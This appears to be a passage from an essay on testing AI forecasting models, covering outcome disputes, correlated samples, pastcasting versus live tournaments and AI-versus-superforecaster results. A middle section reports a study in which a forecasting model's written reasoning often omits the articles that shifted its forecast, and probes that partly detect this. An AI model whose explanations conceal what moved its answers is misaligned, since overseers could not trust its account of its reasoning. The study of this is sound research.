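Choosing only the questions that a model got wrong, as in the review of Opus 4.6's misses, is even worse. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), AI agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of the questions. They would seem to have no skill if judged on those questions alone.

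That benchmark poses all 287 of its questions as of 1 July 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models it tests. This protects against leaks, but one surprise later that summer could have affected many of the answers at once. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. When the questions are about promises, some of those periods should include an election or a change of government.

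### Disputed outcomes and small samples

In the main example, governments failed to keep 90 of the 200 promises in full. If they partly kept 30 of these, counting those as kept would raise the share of promises kept from 55% to 70% and the ratio that the outcomes support from 2.9 to 5.4. The model's ratio of 7 would then fall within the margin of error. So the forecasting question has to state the standard that the tester uses to judge the outcome.

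Simple mistakes in recording outcomes matter less unless the forecasts are close to certain. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool looked up the outcomes. If governments kept 95% of a set of promises and the tester got 5% of the outcomes wrong at random, the recorded rate would be about 90%, and a model that correctly forecast 95% would look overconfident. Paleka and colleagues also mention disputed and mistaken rulings on the prediction market Polymarket, so copying a market's ruling doesn't replace checking the documents.

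The margin of 7 points assumes that the 200 outcomes are independent, but promises by one government often fail together when it loses power. Suppose the promises come from 20 governments, ten from each, and the outcomes within a government have a correlation of 0.2. The 200 promises then give about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the margin grows to 12 points. The test could still show that a forecast of 75% is too high, but it could no longer distinguish a forecast of 65% from the right answer. Adding promises from new governments narrows the margin more than adding the same number from governments already in the test.

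### Reasoning that omits what moved the forecast

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, show why reading a model's explanation is an unreliable way to tell how much weight it gave to a promise. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting that reads news articles, writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer with a probability.

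One study removed one article at a time and measured how much the forecast probability and the reasoning changed. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all cases, the correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning was only 0.215.

Some of the 107 cases may be noise, because each probability was averaged over only three runs, and a 5-point shift can happen by chance. Sarfati and colleagues also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which can miss a small edit that alters the meaning. The 23% figure is therefore rough, and larger models may differ.

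The model was more open about relying on false evidence. When Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model followed the article and cited it in 81.2% of cases. It mentioned the article but resisted it in 14.7%, and followed it without mentioning it in 2.5%. The model's explanations would have helped a reader spot the bad source, but it was still misled far too often.

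Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to estimate whether the model's answer was correct. Changes in the probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.565 with changes in the forecast, and correctly indicated the direction of the forecast change in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed, the direction was right 78.5% of the time. A probe could therefore flag some hidden influences, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

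Anyone can test how much a document affects a model's forecast by removing it and asking the same question again. If removing a minister's promise lowers the forecast from 75% to 30%, the promise affected the forecast, even if it doesn't appear in the model's explanation.

### Past questions and live tournaments

Pastcasting, which asks a model to forecast events that have already happened, gives results within days and lets a tester repeat the same question with different speakers, languages and documents. Live testing has to wait until the promises come due, but the model can't already know the outcome. This difference has mattered in the debate over whether AI models can match superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

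Phan and colleagues' *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (2024) reported that a model scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a crowd of human forecasters, where lower is better. But the model beat the crowd only after the researchers recalibrated its probabilities, and they didn't recalibrate the crowd's. Danny Halawi, another researcher, couldn't reproduce the result on different questions.

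A later system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on past questions, and superforecasters scored 0.111. Its live test couldn't confirm this result because it covered only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters.

Paleka and colleagues add that a model may find the crowd's forecast online and copy it. Matching the crowd would then be evidence of good research but not of independent judgement. They suggest giving the model the market's forecast and measuring whether it can do better.

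Human forecasters beat AI models in early live tests. In Karger and colleagues' first comparison, on 200 questions from 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model. In each of four quarterly comparisons by Metaculus between mid-2024 and mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots, though one of the gaps could have been due to chance.

Bots have since caught up with the best humans in at least one live tournament. According to FutureSearch, a bot called laertes led the Metaculus Cup in the summer of 2026, ahead of every human, and FutureSearch's own bot beat the third-placed human. Paleka and colleagues point out that tournament rankings can reward bold guesses as well as good judgement, because a forecaster who takes a big risk on one major event and turns out to be right may finish above a better calibrated rival. Tournaments also include many questions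 that don't depend on official statements, so a winning bot could still trust ministers too much.

A live version of the promise test would record both forecasts on the day a government makes a promise, before anyone can know the result. The tester could measure the model's ratio immediately, but would have to wait for the deadlines to learn what ratio the promises deserved. If a model gives old promises a ratio of 3 and similar new ones a ratio of 7, it may have appeared to weigh the old promises well only because its training data included their outcomes.
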